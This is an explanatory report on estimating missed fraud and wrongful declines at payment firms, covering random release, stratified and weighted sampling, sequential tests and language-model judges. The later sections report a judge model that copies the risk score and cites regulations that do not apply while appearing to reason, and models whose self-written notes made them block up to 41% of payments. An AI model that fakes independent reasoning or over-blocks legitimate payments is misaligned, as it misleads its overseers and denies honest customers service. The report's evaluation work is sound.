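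A declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, so the firm's records would look the same whether 1,000 or 29,000 of its 30,000 daily declines were fraudulent. This is the selective labels problem, in which a system's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Lenders have it too, since an applicant they turn away can't default. Prati and de Faria treat delayed and selective labels within one framework, but a delayed label only postpones the estimate, while a label that the model's decision prevents can bias it permanently.

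The gap also makes the next model worse. Manapat gives the example of a firm that trains a fraud model, blocks the payments it scores highly, and a year later trains a replacement in the same way on newer data. The replacement is much worse because the first model had been blocking the most obvious fraud, so the second had hardly any examples of it to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says that this does not explain so large a drop.

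Manapat's remedy is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model would have blocked, and count how many turn out to be fraudulent. If the firm approves one in 20 of these payments, each one represents 20 that the model would have blocked. In his made-up example, the model would have blocked 100,000 of a million payments. The firm approves 5,000 of them, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds had scores low enough for the model to approve them, so the model's sensitivity is about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

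The invented firm could release 1% of its 30,000 daily declines. Of the 300 payments released, about 70 would be fraudulent and 230 legitimate. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 23,000 wrongful declines. The standard error is

30,000 × √(0.767 × 0.233 / 300) ≈ 730

so the 95% margin is about 1,400 either way. Together with the chargebacks on ordinary approvals, this lets the firm estimate all four inner cells of its table. The released payments still have the usual defects of chargeback data, however. If one victim in ten never reported, 7 of the 70 frauds would pass as honest payments and the estimate would rise to 23,700.

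Stripe's method releases payments at different rates. Stripe would learn little from releasing a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent, so Manapat recommends releasing many just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. Stripe records each payment's probability of release and weights the outcome by one divided by that probability. It can then test any number of new thresholds or models on the same data. The drawback is that rare releases get very large weights. When Stripe charted its results over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 had entered or left the window.

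The calculation also assumes that the released payments are independent, but fraudsters often try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole checkout session instead of making a separate random choice for each attempt.

### The price of random release

At the invented firm, a 1% release would let through 70 frauds a day that the system would have stopped. At $100 per fraud on average, with none of the money recovered, that would cost about $2.6 million a year. The firm could spend far less. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses. On the same assumptions, that would pay for about 430 releases a month, enough to estimate the month's average number of wrongful declines per day to within about 1,200. Since outcomes take weeks to arrive, the firm has little reason to pay for a new estimate every day.

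The ethical objection is that the firm lets someone be defrauded in order to learn from it. The cardholder has not agreed to take part in the experiment. Even cardholders who get their money back have to notice the charge, dispute it and replace the card, and those who don't notice it lose the money. The merchant may also lose money through the chargeback.

A defender can reply that every threshold lets some fraud through, and that this firm already approves 3,000 frauds a day because stopping them would inconvenience too many honest customers. The 230 honest customers whose payments go through also benefit directly. But failing to recognise a fraud is different from approving a payment that the firm's own system has marked as probably fraudulent. The objection is strongest when the potential loss is large or the victim may not get the money back.

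A firm can meet much of it by releasing only small payments, watching the released accounts closely and reimbursing everyone affected without waiting for a complaint. But these protections limit what the firm can learn. If it never releases payments above $500, it learns nothing from the releases about how often it wrongly declines larger ones, and customers may mind those declines most.

### What NIST found about monitoring

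The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found many of the same difficulties outside payments. Its staff held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The publication is mainly about generative AI and collects opinions rather than measurements, so it is evidence of which problems practitioners have not yet solved, but not of how large those problems are.

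Participants complained that they lacked ground truth, or reliable labels to compare a system's output with. One of the papers reviewed describes such labels as often late, costly or unavailable. Participants also lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, and did not know how to tell when a model had gone stale or how far a figure should move from its baseline before someone acts. Some mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are plentiful rather than where the answer is likely to be. A fraud team that watches its score distribution because the scores are always available is open to the same criticism. However, fraud teams have an advantage over many others because chargebacks eventually supply labels for most of the fraud they miss.

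Rao and colleagues also list the difficulty of scaling human monitoring as systems grow. Workshop participants asked how to combine human labelling with a judge model, and the publication leaves open how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring.

One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A payment firm needs that plan before it detects one. The obvious response to a rise in fraud is to decline more payments, which will also block more honest customers. The firm's outcome data will not show how many honest customers it blocks unless it is already approving a few randomly chosen payments that it would otherwise decline.

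## How should decisions be sampled, and how many must be reviewed?

Random release lets the invented firm measure its wrongful declines. Missed fraud is much harder to measure by sampling, because only 3,000 of the 9,970,000 payments the firm approves each day are fraudulent. If the fifty reviewers check 5,000 approvals a day, chosen purely at random, they will find an average of 1.5 missed frauds a day, and none on 22% of days.

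A day with no finds proves very little. If a share p of approvals is fraudulent, the chance that n randomly chosen approvals include no fraud is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 5,000 reviews, it gives an upper limit of 0.06%, or about 6,000 missed frauds a day, so a sample with no missed frauds can't rule out twice the real number. To show with the same confidence that the firm misses no more than 300 frauds a day, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 approvals and find no fraud.

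All the arithmetic here assumes that reviewers are always right, but they sometimes make mistakes. If they mistook one honest payment in a thousand for fraud, they would report five false alarms a day along with 1.5 real frauds.

### How many reviews an estimate takes

To estimate a rate p to within a fraction r of its true value, with 95% confidence, the firm needs a sample of about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

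For a margin of 20%, the reviewers have to find about 96 missed frauds (1.96² / 0.2²), however rare fraud is. At this firm's rate, that means checking about 319,000 approvals, which would take them 64 days. The result would be an average over two months, during which the fraud may have changed. A daily estimate with the same margin would take about 3,200 reviewers.

Declines need a far smaller sample, about 30 by the same formula, because 77% of them are wrongful. It may still be hard to find out whether a given declined payment was legitimate.

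A random sample is also more likely to catch a fault that affects many items than one that affects few. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the chance of drawing at least one of k bad items as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is now the chance of drawing any one item. An audit that draws 10% of items has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of including a single bad item. The invented firm draws about one approval in 2,000. If a software fault wrongly approved 1,000 payments in a day, the sample would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them.

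### Finding fraud and measuring it

The reviewers would find much more fraud if they used the fraud scores to choose which payments to review. Suppose the 1% of approvals with the highest scores (99,700 payments) contain 1,800 of the 3,000 missed frauds, and the other 9,870,300 approvals contain 1,200. The fraud rate is then 1.8% in the top group, almost 150 times the 0.012% rate in the rest.

In stratified sampling, the firm draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum. It multiplies the fraud rate found in each group by the size of the group and adds the results to estimate the total. The standard error of that total is

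SE = √( sum over groups of N² × p × (1 − p) / n )

where N is the number of payments in a group, p its fraud rate and n the number of reviews there. The firm can divide its 5,000 reviews in many ways:

| Reviews in top 1% | Reviews in the rest | Missed frauds found per day | Standard error of estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample (about 50) | about 4,950 | 1.5 | 2,450 |
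| 540 | 4,460 | 10 | 1,730 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 54 | 2,450 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 72 | 3,450 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 90 | no estimate possible |

With 4,000 reviews in the top group, the firm finds 72 missed frauds a day but estimates the total less accurately than it would with a simple random sample. This is because each of the other 1,000 reviews represents 9,870 payments. On 89% of days those reviews find no fraud, and the estimate is around 1,800. On the remaining days, each fraud they find adds 9,870 to the estimate. The estimates average 3,000 over a long period, but very few are close to that figure.

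The second row is the most precise. It uses Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to

N × √( p × (1 − p) )

This comes to about 13,300 for the top group and 108,800 for the rest, so the top group gets 11% of the reviews. The variance is half that of a simple random sample, so the firm could estimate missed fraud to within 20% in 32 days instead of 64. To work out the split, the firm must first guess the fraud rates, perhaps from old chargebacks. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

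The allocation in the third row may be the most attractive in practice. It divides the reviews in proportion to the number of frauds in each group, and finds 36 times as many frauds as a simple random sample with no loss of precision. Finding more frauds starts to reduce precision only when the firm concentrates its reviews more heavily than that.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same conflict and uses separate audits for the two jobs. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and audits other returns because they look suspicious. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as their population and compared several methods of choosing 600 returns a year from it.

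| Method of choosing returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error of estimate | Standard deviation of estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus some random choices | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, weighted towards high risk | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

The second and third methods estimated the total from a model's predictions, and their estimates were steady but biased. Compared with purely random selection, the last method found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax, and its estimates were close to unbiased but 1.7 times as spread out. Missed fraud is a harder case because it is much rarer. Nearly half of the purely random audits found at least $200 of unpaid tax, whereas one approval in 3,300 at the invented firm is fraudulent.

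A payment firm can review a random sample of approved payments without the customers knowing, so it avoids the burden that critics say random IRS audits place on honest taxpayers.

### Giving payments unequal chances

A firm does not have to divide its payments into groups. It can give every payment its own chance of selection and correct for the differences afterwards. For m draws with replacement, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator of the total number of missed frauds is

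estimated total = (1 / m) × sum over draws of (y / p)

Here y is 1 if the payment is a missed fraud and 0 if not, and p is the probability of picking that payment on any one draw. A fraud with a small chance of selection counts for more because it represents many similar frauds that were not picked. Manapat corrects for Stripe's varied release rates in the same way. The risk-weighted method in the tax study uses the closely related Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which uses each item's chance of being in the sample at all.

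Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, studied how auditors can estimate the share of a company's recorded money that is misstated. They show that the estimate has the lowest variance when each transaction's chance of being drawn is proportional to the amount misstated, because every draw would then give the same, correct estimate. Auditors don't know those amounts in advance, so Shekhar and colleagues propose drawing in proportion to the transaction's value, or to its value multiplied by a model's predicted error if the predictions are reliable. A payment firm that wanted to measure money lost to fraud could do the same, and would check large payments more often than small ones.

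If the firm is counting frauds, the best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the probability of fraud, as long as that probability is small. Drawing in proportion to the score itself selects too few low-scoring payments. Each payment is either fraudulent or not, so a few with low scores turn out to be frauds, and these carry the largest weights in the estimate. Neyman allocation gives the same answer. The fraud rate in the top group is almost 150 times that in the rest, so a payment in the top group is about 12 times as likely to be reviewed.

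Payments can have different chances of being sampled, but every payment must have some chance. Neither reweighting nor a larger sample can make up for leaving out payments that could never be selected. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a study of website security, compared random samples from a well-known list of websites with a broader collection of web pages. Even large samples from the list could underestimate how common the security problems were by about 30%.

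Banks take this risk when they use below-the-line testing, a common check on their anti-money-laundering systems. Sardine, the vendor whose models Raise adopted, describes it as sampling activity that fell just below the alert threshold to see whether any of it should have raised an alert. This is a sensible way to check the threshold, but at the invented firm, a sample drawn only from the top 1% of approvals could not reveal the other 1,200 missed frauds. The amount of testing also matters. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) warns that regulators have taken action against banks that let the number of available staff determine their testing results.

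Leaving low-scoring cases out of the sample can also harm the scoring model. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers, who can usually establish fraud only by investigating a claim. In its simulations, an insurer that always investigated the claims with the highest predicted risk could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, while one that drew claims at random in proportion to predicted risk learned it. A payment firm is less exposed to this problem with the payments it approves, because chargebacks reveal many frauds that nobody reviewed.

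Unequal weights have a cost, and a common measure of it is Kish's effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of reviews. For the split of 4,000 and 1,000 it is only about 1,020, which correctly indicates a problem. For the split of 3,000 and 2,000 it is about 2,040, even though that split measures missed fraud as precisely as 5,000 simple random reviews. The formula accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not the precision gained by sampling more frauds, so a firm should track both this figure and the number of frauds sampled.

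### Pinterest's daily sample

The most complete published example of such a system is Pinterest's, described by Dobi and colleagues, which measures content moderation rather than fraud. Each day it estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. When they wrote, Pinterest had been running it for over a year in several policy areas.

The system gives every item of content a sampling weight:

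w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the item's number of views that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly the sample favours popular and risky items. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item's weight is roughly its views multiplied by its score. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero even when the score is tiny. An item with no score gets a stand-in value, such as the day's median.

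Pinterest's software draws the sample as the data stream past. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(U) / w, where w is the item's sampling weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, so it never has to hold the full population of tens of millions of items in memory. A payment firm could use the same method. A language model then labels each sampled item using a written policy, and the Hansen-Hurwitz method turns the labels into an estimate with a confidence interval. Because Pinterest stores a breakdown of each sampled item's views, staff can use one sample to compare countries, parts of the site, or newer and older content.

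| Policy area | Labels per day | Violations in sample, compared with weighting by views alone | Smallest detectable weekly change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times as many | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times as many | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times as many | 5.0% |

The last column shows the change, relative to the normal level, that Pinterest would detect 80% of the time by comparing one week's average with another's. The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, so Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case and check it against past data.

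Dobi and colleagues used simulations to test how heavily sampling should rely on the score, which γ controls. They generated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the number of labels, and a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate. They recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

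They also made the risk score worse at telling violations from other content, as might happen when a model ages. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe. Staying unbiased when the score is poor is a great advantage of probability sampling for a fraud team, which has reason to doubt its scoring model.

Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and leaves action against items or users to separate processes. A payment firm would probably want to act on the missed frauds it found.

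The invented firm would also struggle to match Pinterest's precision. Detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day takes roughly 900 violations in each day's sample, by Dobi and colleagues' formula, so violations in area C must be far more common than missed fraud. With 5,000 reviews a day under Neyman allocation, the firm could reliably detect only week-to-week changes of about 86% or more. If a judge model labelled 100,000 approvals a day without error, that threshold would fall to about 19%. Lowering it to 6% with the same two groups would take more than 800,000 labels a day, although using the scores more finely would reduce that number.

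Labelling more items doesn't always help. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in what people post explain more of the daily movement than sampling error does. After an alert, Pinterest has the model label the same items again and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting that the change is real.

### Whether a payment firm has published the same thing

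No payment firm seems to have published an equivalent system, which would take a daily probability sample of all approvals, label it with a judge model and reweight the estimates. Some may well run one privately.

Stripe's random release is the closest public method, but it samples payments that the model would have declined and gets its labels from chargebacks. For approved payments, Stripe waits for the outcomes, but a platform that relies on user reports cannot do this. That may be why payment firms have felt less need for a system like Pinterest's.

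A sample could still provide an earlier figure and include frauds that victims never notice. But even with Neyman allocation, the firm would need more than four months of reviews to distinguish a gap of 300 unreported frauds a day from chance.

Fraud researchers also use samples with extra fraud in them, but to compare detection systems. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a language-model system on 16,140 transactions from nine weeks of a real payment stream. The sample includes every known fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so 5.04% of it is fraudulent. Such a sample can't measure how much fraud a firm is missing today, because drawing it requires already knowing which payments were fraudulent.

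### Reading the results every day

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether a batch of goods is good enough without inspecting all of it. The inspector fixes a sample size and a maximum number of defects, and the batch passes if the sample contains no more than that. The strictest plan allows no defects. Such a plan would be useless for the invented firm, because requiring no missed fraud in a random sample of 5,000 approvals each day would fail 78% of normal days.

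A better plan would detect when missed frauds double from the normal 3,000 a day to 6,000. If the firm accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at the normal level and a 10% chance of overlooking a doubling, it has to review about 41,200 randomly chosen approvals and raise an alarm if more than 18 are fraudulent. The fifty reviewers would need just over eight days to do this.

Managers won't wait eight days to look at the results, but each additional look raises the risk of a false alarm. If the firm tested each day's results separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days. Testing the running total each day raises the risk more slowly.

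Sequential tests allow the firm to check results repeatedly as they come in. Abraham Wald's classic version from the 1940s keeps a running score, much like the CUSUM chart. In this example, each missed fraud adds 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to the score, and each day's 5,000 reviews subtract 1.5. The firm raises an alarm if the score reaches 2.89 and declares the level of missed fraud normal if it falls to −2.25. The error rates are about the same as in the fixed plan, but the test takes only four or five days on average. Restarting it after every "normal" result would produce a false alarm roughly once every three months.

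An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence removes this restriction. *RiLACS* (2021), a paper on election audits, defines it as a series of intervals, one after each item checked, that all simultaneously contain the true value with at least the stated probability. Auditors can therefore stop once the interval is narrow enough, or continue for extra assurance, without raising the risk of error.

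Shekhar and colleagues build confidence sequences for financial audits using imaginary bets. For each possible value of the misstated share, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor rules out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. The method can also use a model's predictions to narrow the interval, and it stops using them if they turn out to be unrelated to the errors. Shekhar and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with funding from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

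Both papers concern a fixed set of items, such as one election's ballots or one year's accounts. A payment firm could use a confidence sequence to estimate how much fraud it missed last month, but it is the wrong tool for detecting a new rise in fraud.

For that purpose, the sample that leans towards high scores is much quicker than a simple random one. With the split of 3,000 and 2,000, reviewers normally find about 54 missed frauds a day, and that number varies by chance by only about seven. If every kind of missed fraud doubled, they would find about 108 and notice the increase the same day. But if all the extra fraud came from a new scheme whose payments got low scores, the 2,000 reviews outside the top group would include one of the scheme's 3,000 daily frauds only about every other day.

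## Can a judge model tell whether a fraud decision was right?

A judge model would let the invented firm sample far more than 5,000 approvals a day, but the extra reviews are useful only if the judge is usually right. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a language model looks for another model's wrong decisions on real payments. The nearest evidence comes from simulated card fraud, language models that score real payments themselves, and anti-money-laundering work. It suggests that a judge can help when it has evidence that the scoring model lacks, but can be close to useless when it is shown the score.

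### How a judge reviews a case

Suppose the firm's software approved a $420 purchase from an online electronics shop, and the payment is now in the sample. Software assembles a case file with the payment details, the cardholder's recent purchases, the device, the delivery address and the firm's written policy. *SR-Fraud* shows what such a file can contain, although its language model scores payments instead of checking decisions. The model receives up to 15 of the customer's latest transactions, with the time since each one, and a summary of how fast and how often the customer has been paying.

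The judge also receives a rubric, a written list of what to check and how to weigh it. This might include checking whether the cardholder has used this device before and whether the amount fits their usual spending. The judge returns a verdict, short reasons that cite entries in the file, and a rating of its confidence. If the file doesn't settle the question, the judge can abstain.

People review the cases the judge abstains on, so the firm can handle only a limited number of them. If the judge reviewed 100,000 approvals a day and abstained on 5%, those 5,000 cases alone would fill the fifty reviewers' day.

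*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* describes the fullest published design, in which judge models review candidate models' risk labels and case summaries outside the live system. Ordinary software first rejects any output that is malformed, omits a required field or cites no evidence. It also measures how closely the output matches a reference answer, if one exists. Several judge models then score the output against a rubric that investigators wrote, and each gives a short rationale and either rates its confidence or abstains. If the judges disagree or are unsure, the case goes to a person, whose answer is added to the test cases for the next round.

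The designers choose a judge by experiment. They compare each candidate's verdicts with investigators' final labels, both overall and within groups such as rare offences. They also swap the order of the answers, hide which model wrote each one and vary their length, to see whether the scores change when they shouldn't. A new judge has to do at least as well as the current one on high-risk cases.

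A judge model chosen for its agreement with investigators may share their mistakes. One that always agreed with the online retailer's analysts would have caught at most half the fraud. Labels that several experts have agreed on should be more accurate than the analysts' decisions.

Computing capacity is not a serious obstacle if the judge reads only a sample. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* reports that one tuned installation handled 3,600 requests an hour, with inputs of about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and very short outputs. That is about 86,000 cases a day. At that rate, the invented firm would need just over one installation to review 100,000 payments a day and about 116 to review all 10 million. It would need many more if the judge reasoned at length or looked up further records.

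### Near-perfect scores on simulated fraud

The most favourable figures come from the Fraud Investigation Assistant, a system that investigates card payments and was mentioned earlier under its former name, FAA. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025), in *FIA Framework*, built it from several language-model agents. One plans each step, another writes and runs code to search the transaction database, and another interprets the resulting charts. For example, if a payment was made 500 miles from the cardholder's home, the system might map the past week's purchases to see whether the cardholder usually shops that far away. When the planning agent predicts that no further step would change its assessment, the system writes a report. A final agent reads the report and classifies the payment as fraudulent or not.

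These verdicts reached F1 scores of 98% and 99% on balanced samples of 500 payments from each of two datasets. But both datasets are simulated, and a capable model may detect a simulator's rules much more easily than a real fraudster's methods. Shuster and colleagues had to remove the word "fraud" from the merchant names in one dataset. On the other dataset, they could not reproduce two rival systems' scores of 99% or more, and they suspect that information from the test data had leaked into the training.

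The verdict comes from a model that reads the system's own investigation. The researchers checked the verdicts against the simulator's labels, so the result isn't circular, but it measures how well the system investigates a payment from scratch, not whether a judge can recognise a mistake in another model's decision. The researchers did use two other language models as judges to rate the quality of the evidence, and had no fraud expert of their own to rate it.

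Fraud made up half of each sample, which matters even more for the invented firm. On the dataset with the 98% score, the system flagged about six of the 250 legitimate payments as fraud, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. If it did equally well on all of the firm's approvals, it would find about 2,950 of the 3,000 missed frauds but also flag about 239,000 honest payments, so only 1.2% of its flags would be right. With only 250 legitimate payments in the sample, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

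In another experiment, Shuster and colleagues kept fraud rare and ran the system on the 1,500 payments, out of about half a million, that a conventional detector was least certain about. The share of fraud caught rose from 68% to 74% on one dataset and from 69% to 79% on the other. This is a better argument for a judge than the 98% figure because the gain came from a small number of well-chosen cases. Each full investigation used more than 200,000 tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the simpler reviews described above, so investigating every payment this way would be wasteful.

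Gabani uses the same system to show how much published work leaves out. Before using a language model in live fraud review, a firm needs to know how long each decision takes, what it costs, what the model's output triggers, whether its explanations are sound and how well it resists manipulation. The evaluation covers 500 investigations in detail but doesn't test resistance to manipulation. Like the survey's other fraud sources, it also gives no clear figure for time or cost per decision.

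Those sources also don't report calibration, which is whether a model that claims 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. A badly calibrated judge will abstain on the wrong cases. Gabani also warns that the published work includes little about card fraud at banks, and that most of the evidence on automated investigations comes from three systems.

### Recent models on real payments

*SR-Fraud* seems to be the closest public test of recent commercial models on real fraud. Researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Ohio State University compared three language models with CatBoost, a conventional machine-learning model for tables of data. The figures below show how many percentage points each language model was ahead of or behind CatBoost.

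| Model and evidence | Precision | Share of frauds caught | Share of fraud value caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, current payment only | −18.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.4, with customer history | −11.8 | +2.8 | −11.0 |
| Opus 4.5, current payment only | −19.2 | −7.1 | −18.0 |
| Opus 4.5, with customer history | −2.1 | −1.5 | −15.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, current payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | −35.7 |
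| Sonnet 4.6, with customer history | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 |

When the language models saw only the payment, all three were clearly worse than CatBoost. Adding recent history closed most of the gap for Opus and Sonnet, although they still caught less of the money lost than CatBoost did. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the models blocked different shares of payments. GPT-5.4 blocked 10.3% without the history, compared with CatBoost's 5%.

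Two other papers found the same weakness. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) reports that language models miss fraud patterns in tables of transaction data, but do much better when given a short list of informative features and some similar past transactions. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found that a language model given only the anti-money-laundering alert had a precision of 31% and a recall of 60%, worse overall than conventional machine learning. A version that retrieved further evidence and checked its reasoning reached 53% precision and 75% recall.

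The most encouraging result for a judge comes from one week of the Coinbase data, when fraudsters made a coordinated burst of 206 small payments. Sonnet 4.6 with customer history caught 38 percentage points more of them than CatBoost did, about 79 extra frauds, without seeing a labelled example of the attack. CatBoost's developers could retrain it only on older fraud, and retraining recovered just 9 points. On a separate set of 55 high-value frauds, Sonnet did 16 points worse than CatBoost. A judge is most useful when it misses different frauds from the scoring model, as Sonnet evidently did here.

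The language model's advantage also depended on the customer having a transaction history. Among customers with at least three earlier transactions, Sonnet's precision was 21 points higher than CatBoost's, but more than a third of the payments came from customers with no earlier transactions. A payment with a stolen card may fall into this group if the card's owner has never bought anything at that shop.

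Letting a language model learn from its own mistakes can make it block far too many payments. In one version of the experiment, each model wrote itself weekly notes on past errors. The notes made the models increasingly likely to treat payments as fraud, and GPT-5.4 ended up blocking 41% of all payments. In the *SR-Fraud* system, a language model instead proposes specific rules, and ordinary software accepts a rule only if confirmed outcomes support it. With those rules, Sonnet caught 12 percentage points more fraud than CatBoost, and its precision was 4.5 points higher.

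However, these results come from one company, which withheld the absolute figures, and the language models scored payments rather than judging someone else's decision. Newer models won't necessarily do better, as the researchers report that later GPT, Opus and Sonnet releases did worse on the same data.

### A judge that copied the score

In both tests, the language model did not see another model's score. A judge reviewing a decision often will, because the score is part of the record. *Who Makes the Decision?*, by Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, examines this case through an audit of a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions, so its evidence comes from anti-money-laundering work.

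In that system, one model gives each transaction a risk score, and another scores the wallets linked to it. A language-model agent gathers evidence, and a second agent retrieves passages from regulations. The judge reads all this and gives a verdict. An automatic check, which the researchers call the gate, cancels the judge's flag if the cited passages don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags any transaction with a linked wallet that scores 0.90 or more, regardless of the judge's verdict.

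The researchers showed the judge each of 76 case files with a risk score of 0.10 and again with a score of 0.90, changing nothing else, to see what it was responding to. They repeated this five times with each of four models and two prompts. Under the system's own prompt, the judge had to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. Some files described money laundering, or a matching lawful case, in plain words. Others contained real Bitcoin transactions, for which the public dataset gives only anonymous numerical features.

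| Judge | Readable cases, system's prompt | Readable cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin transactions, system's prompt | Bitcoin transactions, neutral prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Each figure shows how many percentage points more often the judge flagged a case at the high score than at the low one. A figure of 100 means the score alone decided the verdict. The system's own judge, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the score almost every time. When the score contradicted readable evidence, Llama 3.1 8B followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. On the Bitcoin transactions, all four models followed the score every time under the system's prompt. Qwen2.5 14B has a zero in the last column because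 it never flagged anything in that test, so the zero doesn't show that it judged independently of the score.

A judge model with no readable evidence can reasonably follow a fairly good detector, but its verdict then gives the firm no new information. At the invented firm, a judge that copied the fraud score would endorse all 9,970,000 approvals and all 30,000 declines, so the firm would estimate that it had missed no fraud and wrongly declined nobody.

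Chaughule and colleagues also worked out which parts of the system were responsible for its flags. They reran 120 cases with the judge, the gate and the wallet rule switched on and off in every combination, and used a method from game theory called the Shapley value:

credit of a component = average change in the chance of a flag when it joins the others, over every order of joining

The complete system flagged a case 58.7% of the time on average. The wallet rule, a single line, accounted for 55.4 percentage points of this, or about 94%. The judge added 11.9 points, all from flags on lawful transactions, and the gate subtracted 8.7 by cancelling most of those flags. The system's written explanations nonetheless quoted regulations and read as if the judge had reasoned its way to each flag.

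The rule also performed poorly. On 74 new transactions that the transaction model had cleared, the system flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 lawful ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge flagged none of the 74.

### Hiding the score

Bono's phishing experiment suggested hiding the machine's verdict from human reviewers until they had decided. The audit found that the equivalent step for a judge model, deleting the score from the judge's file, doesn't make it independent. Without the score, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 89% of the illicit Bitcoin transactions and 87% of the lawful ones. It had relied on the score so completely that it could hardly tell the cases apart without it.

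In a fuller redesign, the researchers hid every score from the judge and sent disagreements between the judge and the wallet rule to a person. Qwen2.5 14B was nevertheless more likely to flag lawful transactions with high scores (72%) than those with low scores (37%). The agent that gathered the evidence had seen the scores and investigated high-scoring transactions differently, which left clues to the score in the files. Using only features such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors, a statistical model could pick out the higher-scoring of two files 80% of the time.

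A payment firm could easily make the same mistake. If its software fetches a year of history for high-scoring payments and a week for the rest, the length of the file reveals whether the score was high. The firm would have to gather the same evidence for every sampled payment, without using the score. It would also have to hide from the judge whether the payment was approved or declined, since that reveals which side of the threshold the score was on. The judge would assess whether the payment looked fraudulent, and ordinary software would then compare that verdict with the score and work out whether the decision had been right.

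Telling the judge to ignore the score is unlikely to be enough. Chaughule and colleagues cite experiments by Lou and Sun in which numerical hints still swayed language models that had been told to ignore them. A firm can test its own judge by repeating the swap on a few hundred cases and counting how many verdicts change. It should also run some of the cases twice with the same score to learn how much the verdicts vary by chance.

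The audit also found that the judge could support its flags with regulations that did not apply. The system checked that any regulation the judge quoted appeared in the retrieved text. The researchers replaced the relevant passages in the readable money-laundering cases with passages about other kinds of laundering. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 90% of the violations, but 50 of its 123 flags quoted a passage that did not apply. Every such quotation passed the check because it matched the retrieved text. Llama 3.1 70B quoted an inapplicable passage in 103 of its 138 flags, so using a larger model did not fix the problem. At a payment firm, a judge could likewise quote a real line of the fraud policy that has nothing to do with the payment.

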